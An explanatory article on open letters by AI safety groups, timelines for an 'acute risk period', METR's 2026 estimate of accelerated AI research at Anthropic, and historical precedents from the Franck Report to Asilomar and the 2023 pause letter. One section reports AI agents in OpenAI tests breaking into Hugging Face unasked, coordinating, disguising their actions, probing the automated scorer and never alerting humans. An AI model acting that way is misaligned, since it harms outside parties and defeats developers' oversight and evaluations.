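# Open letters and emergency statements by AI safety groups: history, effects and timing

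## What are open letters and emergency statements, and what is an acute risk period?

An open letter is a public text that named signatories address to decision-makers but also want the public to read. Nonprofit groups concerned with AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, have organised such letters since 2015, and much more often since 2023. Researchers, company employees and public figures have used them to ask AI companies and governments for restraint, ranging from more safety research to an international ban on building certain systems. An emergency statement is a public call in which a list of signatories or a single organisation argues that the danger is near and that action cannot wait for the usual process of hearings and legislation.

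An acute risk period is a limited time in which the chance of an irreversible catastrophe is unusually high. In the second half of 2026, several of these groups came to think that the world had entered one or was about to. Other people who follow AI closely think the groups are mistaken or years too early.

### The parts of a letter

A letter has a claim about the danger, an ask (the specific action the signatories want), an addressee, signatories and an organiser. For example, nearly 1,400 employees of technology companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a July 2026 letter, according to Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*. They claimed that AI capabilities may soon grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems, and asked the US government to begin planning for a coordinated slowdown. The signatories included the chief scientist of OpenAI,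 the chief executive of Anthropic and a co-founder of Google DeepMind, which are among the companies that would have to slow down.

People who feared losing control of their own products asked a government only to start planning, which was a modest request compared with their claim. The same mismatch can occur in any letter. Readers can also accept the claim and reject the request, since someone may believe the danger is real and still think a slowdown would only hand the lead to a rival country. A signature does not show how the signatory weighed the claim and the request.

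The organiser drafts the text, recruits the first signatories, checks that the names are genuine and chooses the release date. Most readers never notice this work, but it largely determines what a letter can achieve.

An emergency statement also needs a claim about time. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, has published something close to one on its website, without signatories. MIRI predicts human extinction as the default result of building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and asks for a globally enforced moratorium "as soon as we can, for as long as necessary". But it gives no date, so a reader could agree with all of it and still believe that superintelligence is thirty years away. An emergency statement has to include an argument that it is closer.

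People can press the same concerns by other means, which differ in who speaks and to whom:

- A petition draws its weight from the number of names rather than from who they are. In the United Kingdom, 10,000 signatures on Parliament's petitions website earn a reply from the government, and at 100,000 a committee considers the matter for debate.
- Lobbyists deal directly with officials, often in private and over the wording of a particular law. Encode AI, a youth-founded group, co-sponsored California's SB 1047 in 2024, a bill on frontier AI safety that the governor vetoed.
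- The writers of an expert report set out evidence and may refrain from asking for anything. The International AI Safety Report, whose first edition a panel under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio published in January 2025, makes no policy recommendations.
- A whistleblower discloses what an employer has kept from view, usually at personal risk. In July 2024 OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that the company's staff agreements unlawfully discouraged employees from going to regulators.

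Open letters can overlap with petitions and whistleblowing. Members of the public could sign the best-known letter of 2023 online, which made it partly a petition, and employees who sign a letter about their own company's products are doing something close to whistleblowing.

### The groups that organise them

Seven organisations recur in this history.

- The Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American nonprofit founded in 2014, organised an early letter on AI research priorities in 2015 and the 2023 letter that called for a six-month pause.
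- The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), in San Francisco, combines research with advocacy and published a one-sentence statement on extinction risk in May 2023.
- MIRI worked for two decades on the theory of keeping advanced AI under control, and since 2023 has put policy and public communication first.
- PauseAI, a volunteer movement that began in the Netherlands in 2023, organises street protests and local campaigning for a halt to frontier development.
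- ControlAI, based in London, briefs legislators one by one and gathers their public support.
- Encode AI began as a student movement and works mainly on American legislation.
- CeSIA, the French Centre for AI Safety, helped to organise the 2025 call for international "red lines", uses and behaviours of AI that governments would agree never to allow.

### Frontier AI and recursive self-improvement

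Nearly all these groups make requests about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. The term has no fixed technical threshold, so a system that was at the frontier in 2023 no longer is. People outside AI companies also get access to frontier systems late. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that Anthropic finished training three models between July and October 2026 that it had not released by early November. The company's employees were already working with systems that legislators and most scientists had never used.

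Much of the alarm comes from what those employees do with the systems. Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is the process in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building more capable successors. If better AI speeds up AI research, each improvement could bring the next one sooner. An "intelligence explosion" is the extreme case, in which this process turns systems like today's into superintelligence within months.

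Writers use "RSI" in two senses, which causes needless disputes. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defines it as "AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI", according to *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, an Associated Press story republished by KSL. By that definition, RSI is a matter of degree and has clearly begun. The Indian Express reserves the word for a system that designs its successor with no human involvement, which nobody has demonstrated. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) places the company somewhere between the two. In September, OpenAI said it had an "automated research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still chose the priorities. It aims to have an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028.

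### Where the phrase "acute risk period" comes from

MIRI (2017) used the phrase "acute risk period" in a December fundraising post, when describing what would have to happen for the long-run future to go well. It argued that good long-run outcomes require a stable period in which people can think carefully about what they want, and that the acute risk period must end before this stable period can begin. MIRI reasoned that if artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most tasks) may cause an existential catastrophe within decades, people will make irreversible decisions under time pressure, and it expected such decisions to go very badly.

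In 2017 MIRI thought the acute risk period would most likely end through AI itself. A careful project with a lead over its rivals would build an aligned AGI, one that reliably does what its developers intend, with only the minimum abilities needed. The project would then use it to develop a technology that removed the danger. MIRI added that it knew of no project that met its conditions. Nine years later MIRI asks for an enforced halt instead, though the phrase "acute risk period" is still in use.

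The philosopher Toby Ord describes a similar but much longer period in his book *The Precipice* (2020). He thinks this period of heightened existential risk began with the first nuclear test in July 1945, and expects it to last a few centuries at most, because humanity will either bring the risks under control or succumb to one of them. He estimated the total chance of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at about one in six, with unaligned AI the largest single risk at one in ten. His proposal also resembles MIRI's in that humanity would first reach safety, then take time to reflect on what to do with the future.

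The main difference is the timescale. Ord's period covers pandemics and nuclear war as well as AI and lasts for generations, while MIRI in 2017 was thinking of AGI over a few decades. The groups that spoke of an emergency in late 2026 meant months or a few years. A danger spread over a century is a reason to build institutions, but an emergency call needs evidence for the shorter timescale in particular. Most of that evidence came from two events in 2026.

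### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents undergoing internal cybersecurity tests at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. An agent here is an AI model that uses software tools to carry out long tasks by itself. Nobody had told the agents to attack an outside company.

OpenAI let three outside researchers study the incident over six days, two from METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit. Their 91-page report, as Platformer described, showed that the agents had worked together in larger numbers than anyone outside had known and had tried to disguise what they did. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information about how the automated scorer would judge them. People had assumed the agents wanted the answers to the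 test, but they could already produce those. The investigators found between three and six cases in which an agent briefly considered alerting a human, but none did.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, wrote afterwards that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", in which agents would first seize control of the AI company. This is a personal impression, and nobody can check the percentage. The findings behind it are more reliable, although the investigators used an OpenAI model to help read the transcripts and said they could not rule out that it had misled them.

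The incident provided much more evidence about whether AI systems would act against their developers' wishes than about how soon they would be capable enough for this to be catastrophic.

### METR's report on Anthropic

The main evidence on that second matter is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data, including test scores for unreleased models.

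The central measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one scale. METR compared how fast Anthropic's models improved on that scale before and after October 2025. According to passages quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, the later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

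Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though a true figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise its researchers. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary on a little-known site, reports that other reasonable choices of analysis gave values from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers lowered the figure to 1.4. Mowshowitz concedes that someone who looked only at public models, without the unreleased ones, could argue for a single jump in 2026 and an otherwise unchanged pace.

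METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the processing power used to make a model, had not caused the current acceleration. It guessed that the use of AI in research accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration, though Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) stresses how uncertain METR considered that share. The models mostly assisted human researchers. They could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of training by themselves, although staff described signs that this might change soon. In informal polls, employees estimated that AI made them up to twelve times faster. METR treated those answers as very weak evidence, because employees gave them with little thought and one person's faster work does not make a whole company faster by the same factor.

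METR said its estimate could be too high or too low. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real improvement, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster by comparison. But further automation could also make progress faster than METR estimated. METR saw no bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress in the next twelve months, but its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the work and it was not confident in the final one.

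The largest caveat is that Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them might show other developers how to go faster too. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, and said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

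So the public has a number and part of its derivation, and must rely on the people who saw the rest. There are reasons to trust them. METR takes no payment from AI companies, though it accepts free use of their models, and it disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the project. Critics told the magazine Mother Jones that an evaluator who depends on a company's goodwill for access is a poor check on that company.

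A companion piece, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), is evidence against the most dramatic readings. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, and also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### From a doubling to an emergency

*Crunch time is now more than ever* (Häggström, 2026) quotes a post in which Cotra extrapolates from AI's effect on research speed. About a year's worth of progress took AI from a modest effect on that speed to a doubling of it. The alarm comes from extrapolating this doubling, which is not by itself a catastrophe. If each further doubling needs the same amount of progress, the next would take six months at twice the speed, the one after that three months, and the one after that six weeks. The series 6 + 3 + 1.5 +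 … adds up to 12 months, so the speed would grow without limit within a year.

Cotra calls this reasoning naive and expects a ceiling somewhere, though very far above present systems. The conclusion depends on the doublings not getting harder. If each one needed twice as much progress as the last, every doubling would take a full year, and progress would be very fast but steady, with no explosion within twelve months. METR's finding about bottlenecks bears on which of these cases is real, but METR trusted that finding least and had to leave it largely unexplained in public.

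Several prominent people found the extrapolation persuasive enough to speak publicly. Buck Shlegeris, who heads Redwood Research, put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three and thought it would probably take over if it came. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the *AI 2027* scenario, wrote that the intelligence explosion seemed to be coming in 2027 "after all". Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, thought there was a reasonable chance that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or a government would fall. In the same weeks, advocacy groups issued their own appeals.

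These people are not fully independent of one another. Cotra works at METR, Christiano is married to her, and Shlegeris pointed his readers to her post for the modelling. They are largely drawing the same inference from the same report. On the other hand, Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher well known for such forecasts, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. People deserve somewhat more credit when they find something they did not predict.

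### Who thinks the danger is not near

Much of the disagreement comes from inside the field. According to Mother Jones, most people in the field who fear AI takeover expect the extreme risks in a few years rather than a few months, and do not regard them as inevitable even then.

Others doubt the measurement. One sceptic of intelligence explosions wrote that METR's report "is missing too much". Within two weeks, on 18 November, OpenAI published a second set of numbers in *Research acceleration* (2026), subtitled *The jagged frontier*. The Russian technology site iXBT reported in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that OpenAI's models had gained 16.4 points a year on an internal version of the Epoch index since August 2025, against the 14 points a year that the research group Epoch AI estimates for the frontier since late 2024. OpenAI's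 rate is about 17 per cent higher, far less than double.

The comparison is imperfect because Epoch's baseline covers all developers and includes the months that OpenAI measured, so it already contains part of any recent speed-up. Still, a twofold acceleration across the industry should show up more strongly than this. Anthropic may be ahead in using AI for research, or its index may overstate the change.

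The help is also uneven, according to OpenAI's figures. Its agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. They succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of the time at writing code for running and serving models. Staff credited people with most of the main ideas behind the company's latest models. A series of research tasks can go no faster than its slowest task allows, which is a reason to expect the doublings to get harder, though the rapid rise since March makes that less certain.

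Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the inference that more capable AI is more dangerous. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity. They argue that inventing a method, building useful products from it and getting organisations to change how they work are separate processes, and that the last takes decades. They also distinguish what a system can do from the power that people give it, and expect audits, access limits and ordinary security to keep people in control. They worry more about drastic restrictions than slow ones, because restrictions could concentrate AI in few hands and leave society less resilient. They wrote nineteen months before METR's report, so they were not replying to it, but on their view a doubling on benchmarks inside one company concerns only the invention of methods.

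The Hugging Face break-in poses a problem for this position because the agents damaged an outside company before the economy had adopted them. Under Narayanan and Kapoor's framework, one possible answer is that a poorly contained test environment is an ordinary security failure with ordinary remedies. They and Cotra disagree about whether such remedies can keep up with more capable agents, and neither the incident nor the report can settle that question.

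Some opponents dispute the request more than the evidence. President Donald Trump and Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed with Amodei's September call for a slowdown, and investors suspected that leading companies wanted rules to shut out competitors. Someone could hold any of these views and still think that progress is accelerating.

Cotra's extrapolation predicts that Anthropic's pace will double again by about April 2027, to about four times the old rate. McCandlish has promised a report with the company's own analysis before then, but outsiders can check the prediction only if Anthropic shares more of its internal data than it allowed METR to publish in November.

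## What did scientists' warnings about nuclear weapons and biotechnology achieve?

Physicists in 1945 and biologists in 1974 called for restraint in their own fields, as some AI researchers do now. Writers on AI usually cite five campaigns from those two fields as precedents. The physicists petitioned the president in 1945, but he never saw the petition. In 1974 the biologists paused some of their own work, and their colleagues went along with it. The other three campaigns had mixed results, and historians still disagree about how much the scientists contributed to them.

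### The Franck Report and the Szilard petition, 1945

By June 1945 Germany had surrendered, and scientists at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, part of the American atomic bomb project, had finished most of their wartime work. A committee of seven of them, led by James Franck, a Nobel laureate and refugee from Germany, wrote a secret memorandum for the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson. The memorandum, *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945), advised against using the bomb on Japan without warning. The committee wanted the United States to demonstrate it first in a desert or on a barren island, in front of representatives of the allied nations, and then to seek international control of nuclear weapons.

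The Franck Report focused mostly on the years after the war. It argued that secrecy would protect the United States for only a few years because other countries already knew the basic physics, and that a surprise nuclear attack would make it hard for anyone to trust an American proposal to abolish the weapon. It added that if an agreement looked unlikely, even demonstrating the bomb might be a mistake, because that would start the arms race sooner. It suggested that other nations might need three or four years to overcome the American head start. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

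Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June, where an aide told him, falsely, that Stimson was out of town, according to the Nuclear Museum's *The Franck Report* (2017). The museum is unsure whether Stimson ever saw the report. But his assistant George Harrison gave him a memorandum on 26 June summarising its main arguments, according to the National Security Archive, a Washington research institute.

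By then a panel of four senior physicists, including Robert Oppenheimer, had given Stimson its opinion. The Science Panel (1945) recommended telling Britain, Russia, France and China about the weapon before using it, but could propose no demonstration likely to end the war. In *Why the United States did not demonstrate the Bomb's power*, von Hippel and Yoshida (2016) point out that the panel considered only whether a demonstration would make Japan surrender, whereas Franck's committee wanted to impress the future parties to an arms control agreement. On 1 June, before Franck's group began to write, Stimson's advisory committee had already settled on military use without warning.

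Leo Szilard, a physicist on Franck's committee, then tried to reach President Truman directly with a petition. An earlier draft asked Truman not to use the bomb at all in that phase of the war. It drew 59 signatures in Chicago, according to a note in *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President*, and he softened it to win more support. The final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), was dated 17 July and had 69 co-signers. It asked Truman not to use atomic bombs unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them.

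The milder request did not help, because the petition never reached Truman. The Nuclear Museum's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016) describes how it was stopped. Military authorities barred it from circulating at Oak Ridge, saying it revealed that a usable weapon existed. At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer talked Edward Teller out of collecting signatures. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, held the petition until August, when Truman and Stimson were in Europe, and Stimson's assistant filed it as secret. Officials later drew up lists that classed the signers as "Important" or "Not Important", often with the dates their employment ended. Gene Dannen, who transcribed the petition from the archives, infers that officials used the lists for retaliation.

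Nobody can know whether a demonstration would have changed anything. The historian Alex Wellerstein doubts it, the Nuclear Museum reports, because even the destruction of a real city did not by itself bring about Japan's surrender. But in a 2026 interview with the American Institute of Physics, *Q&A*, he also argues that Truman realised only after the bombing that Hiroshima was a city and not a military installation. Franck's committee had written of the "wholesale destruction of civilian life". If Wellerstein is right, reading that phrase might at least have led Truman to ask about the target.

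Secrecy rules kept both texts from the public, so neither was an open letter. Scientists had more success once they could speak openly. According to the American Physical Society (APS), they lobbied against the May-Johnson bill, which they feared would leave atomic research under military control, and Truman withdrew his support for it before the end of November 1945. In 1946 he signed the McMahon Act, which put atomic energy under civilian authority over Groves's objections, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Negotiations at the United Nations failed to establish international control, which Franck's committee cared about most.

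### The Russell–Einstein Manifesto and Pugwash

In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific produced a much larger explosion than its designers expected. Radioactive fallout sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat and killed one of them. *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War* (Kraft, Nehring and Sachse, 2018) describes how the accident drew worldwide attention to fallout and led scientists to challenge official assurances that it was harmless.

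The philosopher Bertrand Russell wrote most of *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (Pugwash, 1955), which was released that July. Its eleven signatories included Albert Einstein, who had died in April, and nine of them already held Nobel prizes. The signatories asked scientists to meet and discuss the danger, and governments to acknowledge publicly that a world war could not serve their purposes and to settle disputes peacefully. They thought a ban on hydrogen bombs alone would collapse as soon as a war began, but they would welcome one as a first step.

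Governments did not renounce war, but the scientists did hold their meeting. It took them two years, partly because of the political difficulties that McMaster University's *Remember your humanity, and forget the rest* mentions. Twenty-two scientists from ten countries met in July 1957 in the village of Pugwash, Nova Scotia, on the estate of the industrialist Cyrus Eaton. They set up a permanent committee, and the Pugwash conferences became a regular channel between scientists on both sides of the Cold War. The committee later cut its ties with Eaton because many Americans had come to see him as pro-Soviet and his funding was undermining its neutrality.

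Pugwash's influence on policy is hard to measure because its participants worked through informal conversations and many of the relevant papers are still classified, as Kraft and colleagues explain. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista has made the fullest case that it had an influence. According to a Physics Today review of his book *Unarmed Forces*, he argues that international movements like Pugwash influenced policy in Moscow and Washington, and he traces in great detail how the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev's approach to a test ban changed. He also credits Pugwash with helping to prepare the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited missile defences.

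Participants claimed more. In a 1972 assessment, available from ICTP, a physics centre in Trieste, the Soviet scientist Mikhail Millionshchikov listed six treaties that he thought had resulted from Pugwash proposals. He was reporting on his own movement to the Soviet Academy of Sciences, so he had reason to overstate its influence. The case study *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile* examines one of these claims. It suggests that the talks, if they had any effect, made Soviet negotiators more willing to propose strict limits on missile defence, but that the ABM Treaty did not depend on them. In both accounts, the manifesto contributed indirectly, by leading to the meetings.

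### Pauling's petition and the test ban

Linus Pauling, an American chemist who had signed the manifesto, made a much narrower request two years later. In May 1957 he, the biologist Barry Commoner and the physicist Edward Condon drafted an appeal for an immediate international agreement to stop nuclear tests. They argued that every test added to the radioactive material spread over the world and would damage the health of living people and later generations. They also hoped that a ban would be a first step towards disarmament. About 2,000 American scientists signed within weeks. In January 1958 Pauling and his wife, Ava Helen Pauling, delivered more than 9,000 signatures from over forty countries to the United Nations. A Senate subcommittee summoned him in 1960 and demanded to know who had helped collect them, but he refused to say.

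The sequence of events makes the petition look more effective than it may have been. The Soviet Union announced a halt to its tests at the end of March 1958, and the United States and Britain stopped that autumn. The halt lasted until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. In August 1963 the three countries signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The Nobel Committee announced a peace prize for Pauling on the day the treaty took effect.

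Other causes also contributed, however. The Soviet Union had just completed a series of tests when it announced its halt, and the United States was about to begin one, so the timing suited Moscow. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 frightened both governments into looking for something they could agree on. Lawrence Wittner, who wrote the standard history of the movement against nuclear weapons, gives public pressure much of the credit for both the halt and the treaty. Marc Trachtenberg, a diplomatic historian, sees the treaty mainly as part of a settlement between the great powers that kept West Germany from acquiring nuclear weapons. The two explanations are compatible, since public fear of fallout could have made a ban attractive to politicians while rivalry between the powers determined when they could sign one.

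The treaty's terms also depended on what each side could verify. Other countries could detect atmospheric tests from far away, but the two sides could not agree on how many inspections they would need to tell small underground tests from earthquakes. They left underground tests out of the treaty, and both countries carried out more tests after 1963 than before. Pauling got most of what he wanted on fallout but very little of the disarmament he hoped would follow.

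### The Berg letter and Asilomar

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and grow it in bacteria, a technique known as recombinant DNA. Some worried that they might accidentally create bacteria that spread cancer genes or resisted antibiotics. The US National Academy of Sciences asked the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg, who had put off one of his own experiments because of such concerns, to form a committee. In July 1974 he and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science*. Many of the scientists best placed to do recombinant DNA experiments signed it, including Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had developed the central method.

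The signatories asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. The first would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The second would link DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause tumours, to DNA that could multiply in bacteria. The signatories also urged caution about a third kind, inserting animal DNA into bacteria, but didn't ask anyone to stop. They asked the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, to set up an advisory committee and write guidelines, and they proposed an international meeting for early the next year.

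All of this happened, and historians have found no clear case of a laboratory breaking the pause. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed to resume most of the work under precautions matched to the estimated danger, from ordinary laboratory practice to sealed facilities, and to use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. They still ruled out a few experiments. James Watson, who had signed the letter, had by then decided that the restrictions were unnecessary. In June 1976 the NIH issued similar guidelines and made compliance a condition of its grants.

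The letter's part in this outcome is clearer than that of the scientists' warnings in the nuclear cases. Its signatories specified each step and who should take it, those people did so within two years, and there was no war or diplomatic crisis that could explain the outcome instead. Historians argue more about whom the process served than about the letter's influence.

### Calls to stop heritable gene editing

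By 2015 a newer method, CRISPR, had made it much easier to change the DNA of a human embryo, and children born from an edited embryo could pass the changes on to their own children. In March of that year Edward Lanphier, who ran a gene-editing company, and four colleagues wrote in *Nature* that researchers should voluntarily stop editing human embryos, even in the laboratory. A week later eighteen scientists and ethicists made a milder appeal in *Science*. They wanted research to continue, but to discourage anyone from trying to produce a child while society discussed the question. Berg and David Baltimore, who had both signed the 1974 letter, signed this one too, and they had Asilomar in mind as the model.

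In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit in Washington said that clinical use of heritable gene editing would be irresponsible until scientists had resolved the safety problems and there was broad agreement in society. In 2017 a committee of the US national academies concluded that clinical trials might be permissible under strict conditions. Critics later said that someone determined to go ahead could read such conditions as permission.

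In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited. Several American scientists had known of his plans but not made them public. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison in 2019 for practising medicine illegally.

In March 2019, eighteen scientists and ethicists from seven countries, again including Berg, published the next letter, in *Nature*. They asked governments to declare a moratorium on clinical use for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, each country could decide for itself, provided that it gave public notice and weighed the question openly. No global moratorium followed. China made it a crime to implant edited embryos in 2021, but the births and the scandal are a more likely cause of that law than the letter. Most scientists have kept to the norm against clinical use, which one scientist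 had broken before the letter was published.

### The five cases compared

| Case | Could the signatories carry out the request themselves? | Who had to comply? | Could a funder or state enforce it? | Did an institution carry the work on? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Franck Report and Szilard petition, 1945 | No | One government | Yes, but only the government they were trying to persuade | Yes, the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, after the war |
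| Russell–Einstein Manifesto, 1955 | They could hold the conference, but not renounce war | All major powers | No | Yes, the Pugwash conferences |
| Pauling's petition, 1957–58 | No | Three nuclear powers, later more | Each state could stop its own tests but not another's | No dedicated one, though other groups campaigned for a ban |
| Berg letter, 1974 | Yes | A small number of mostly academic laboratories | Yes, the NIH through its grants | Yes, an NIH advisory committee |
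| Gene-editing calls, 2015 and 2019 | Only for their own work | Any capable laboratory or clinic in the world | Yes in some countries, not across borders | Yes, international summits and a World Health Organization committee |

Five cases cannot prove a rule, and these may be well known because something unusual happened. Still, only the Berg letter has a favourable answer in every column, and only its signatories got everything they asked for within two years. The gene-editing calls came from people, some of them Berg signatories, who could stop their own work but not the secret work of a scientist in another country. Franck and Szilard had only one actor to persuade, but that actor had already decided.

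Institutions seem to have mattered more over decades than over months. Pugwash gave scientists a reason to keep talking after newspapers stopped covering the manifesto, and Franck's committee became the core of the *Bulletin*. But an institution cannot help much when the decision is a few weeks away, as it was in July 1945.

### Does Asilomar show that a scientific pause can work?

Supporters of later pauses, including the organisers of the 2023 letter on AI, have cited biotechnology as proof that scientists can hold back. Researchers in several countries did stop promising work on request between July 1974 and February 1975, but this does not show that the pause prevented a disaster. Most biologists later concluded that the experiments were far less dangerous than they had feared, and the NIH began to relax its rules in 1978.

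Several conditions made it easy for researchers to comply with the pause. They gave up only some experiments, for about seven months, and continued the rest of their work. Hardly any of them had a product to sell, since Boyer did not co-found Genentech, the first well-known company in the field, until 1976. They had little to gain from unpublished results, and publishing a forbidden experiment would have revealed the breach to colleagues and the NIH. They also knew what would end the pause, because they had planned the meeting from the start and could expect it to produce workable safety measures.

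Competing AI companies face nearly the opposite situation. A company that stops may lose customers and staff to one that does not. Companies earn money from models without publishing how they made them, and outsiders may not even know which models exist, as with Anthropic's unreleased ones. No single funder could withdraw its money from all the companies. The number of parties to an agreement might be no larger than in 1974, because few organisations can afford to train a frontier model. But even a small group can fail to agree if each member has a great deal to lose by stopping first.

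Commercial competition soon weakened such rules in biology. By 1977 several groups were racing to clone the gene for insulin, which promised to be a valuable drug. Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco used a DNA carrier that the NIH had not yet certified, and the breach became public only months later. The NIH guidelines did not bind privately funded companies, and bills in Congress to extend them to industry failed.

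Critics argue that Asilomar succeeded by leaving out the hardest questions. The organisers kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda and concentrated on laboratory safety. Nearly everyone with a say was a biologist, although the people at risk included laboratory staff and neighbours. The historian Susan Wright argues that framing the issue as laboratory safety helped scientists keep control of their field and avoid legislation. In 1976, residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts learned of Harvard's plans for a recombinant DNA laboratory. The city council responded with its own moratorium, which lasted several months, and a board of ordinary citizens then proposed rules somewhat stricter than those of the NIH.

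The organisers could answer that they reached agreement in less than four days because the agenda was narrow. In *Nature* in 2008, Berg, one of the organisers, doubted that a meeting like Asilomar could settle newer disputes in biology, because commercial interests and ethical conflicts had become too strong.

The decision to leave out weapons looks worse in hindsight. When Soviet scientists attended Asilomar, their government was building up Biopreparat, a secret biological weapons programme that later used genetic engineering. Neither the pause nor the guidelines restrained it.

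## What did the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause ask for, and what happened?

Like Paul Berg's committee in 1974, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) began by addressing researchers in its own field. In January 2015 it published an open letter on research priorities, which its founders had developed with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, according to FLI's *AI FAQ* (2015). The signatories wanted more research on making AI systems reliable and beneficial, and attached a list of suitable projects, but did not ask anyone to stop any work. Thousands of people signed, including Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, and within days Musk pledged ten million dollars for such research.

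FLI first asked for restraint in July 2015, in a letter from AI and robotics researchers calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons, meaning those that select and attack targets without meaningful human control. In September 2026, ministers and UN officials were still calling for treaty negotiations to begin. In January 2017, FLI held a conference at Asilomar, where the biologists had met in 1975. Participants drew up 23 principles for AI, including that developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety and should keep recursively self-improving systems under strict control. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind endorsed the principles, which committed them to little because the text required no particular action.

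### The argument and the request

The next major letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), is dated 22 March 2023, though most people first heard of it about a week later. OpenAI had released GPT-4, then the most capable language model on the market, on 14 March. According to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), its staff wrote the text after consulting Russell, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of several nonprofits. The other signatories did not help draft it.

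The argument starts from the Asilomar principle that advanced AI could profoundly change life on Earth, so people should plan for it and manage it with matching care. FLI said that nobody was doing this, because companies were racing to build systems that even their creators could not understand, predict or reliably control. It added that AI was becoming competitive with people at general tasks, and asked whether society should let machines flood it with propaganda, whether it should automate all jobs, including the fulfilling ones, and whether it should develop nonhuman minds that might replace people and risk losing control of civilisation. It said unelected technology leaders had no right to make these choices for everyone.

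FLI therefore argued that developers should build powerful AI only once they are confident that its effects will be positive and its risks manageable. The greater the possible effects, the stronger the grounds for that confidence should be. FLI then cited a recent OpenAI statement that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and for the most advanced developers to limit how fast they increased computing power. FLI replied, "We agree. That point is now."

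The signatories called on all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange a pause quickly. During the pause, developers and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. The protocols were meant to ensure that any system that followed them was safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". Other AI research and the sale of existing products could continue.

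FLI also asked developers to help policymakers develop regulation. Its proposals included new regulatory authorities, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks for synthetic media, auditing, liability for harm and public funding for safety research. It published a separate paper of policy recommendations on 12 April.

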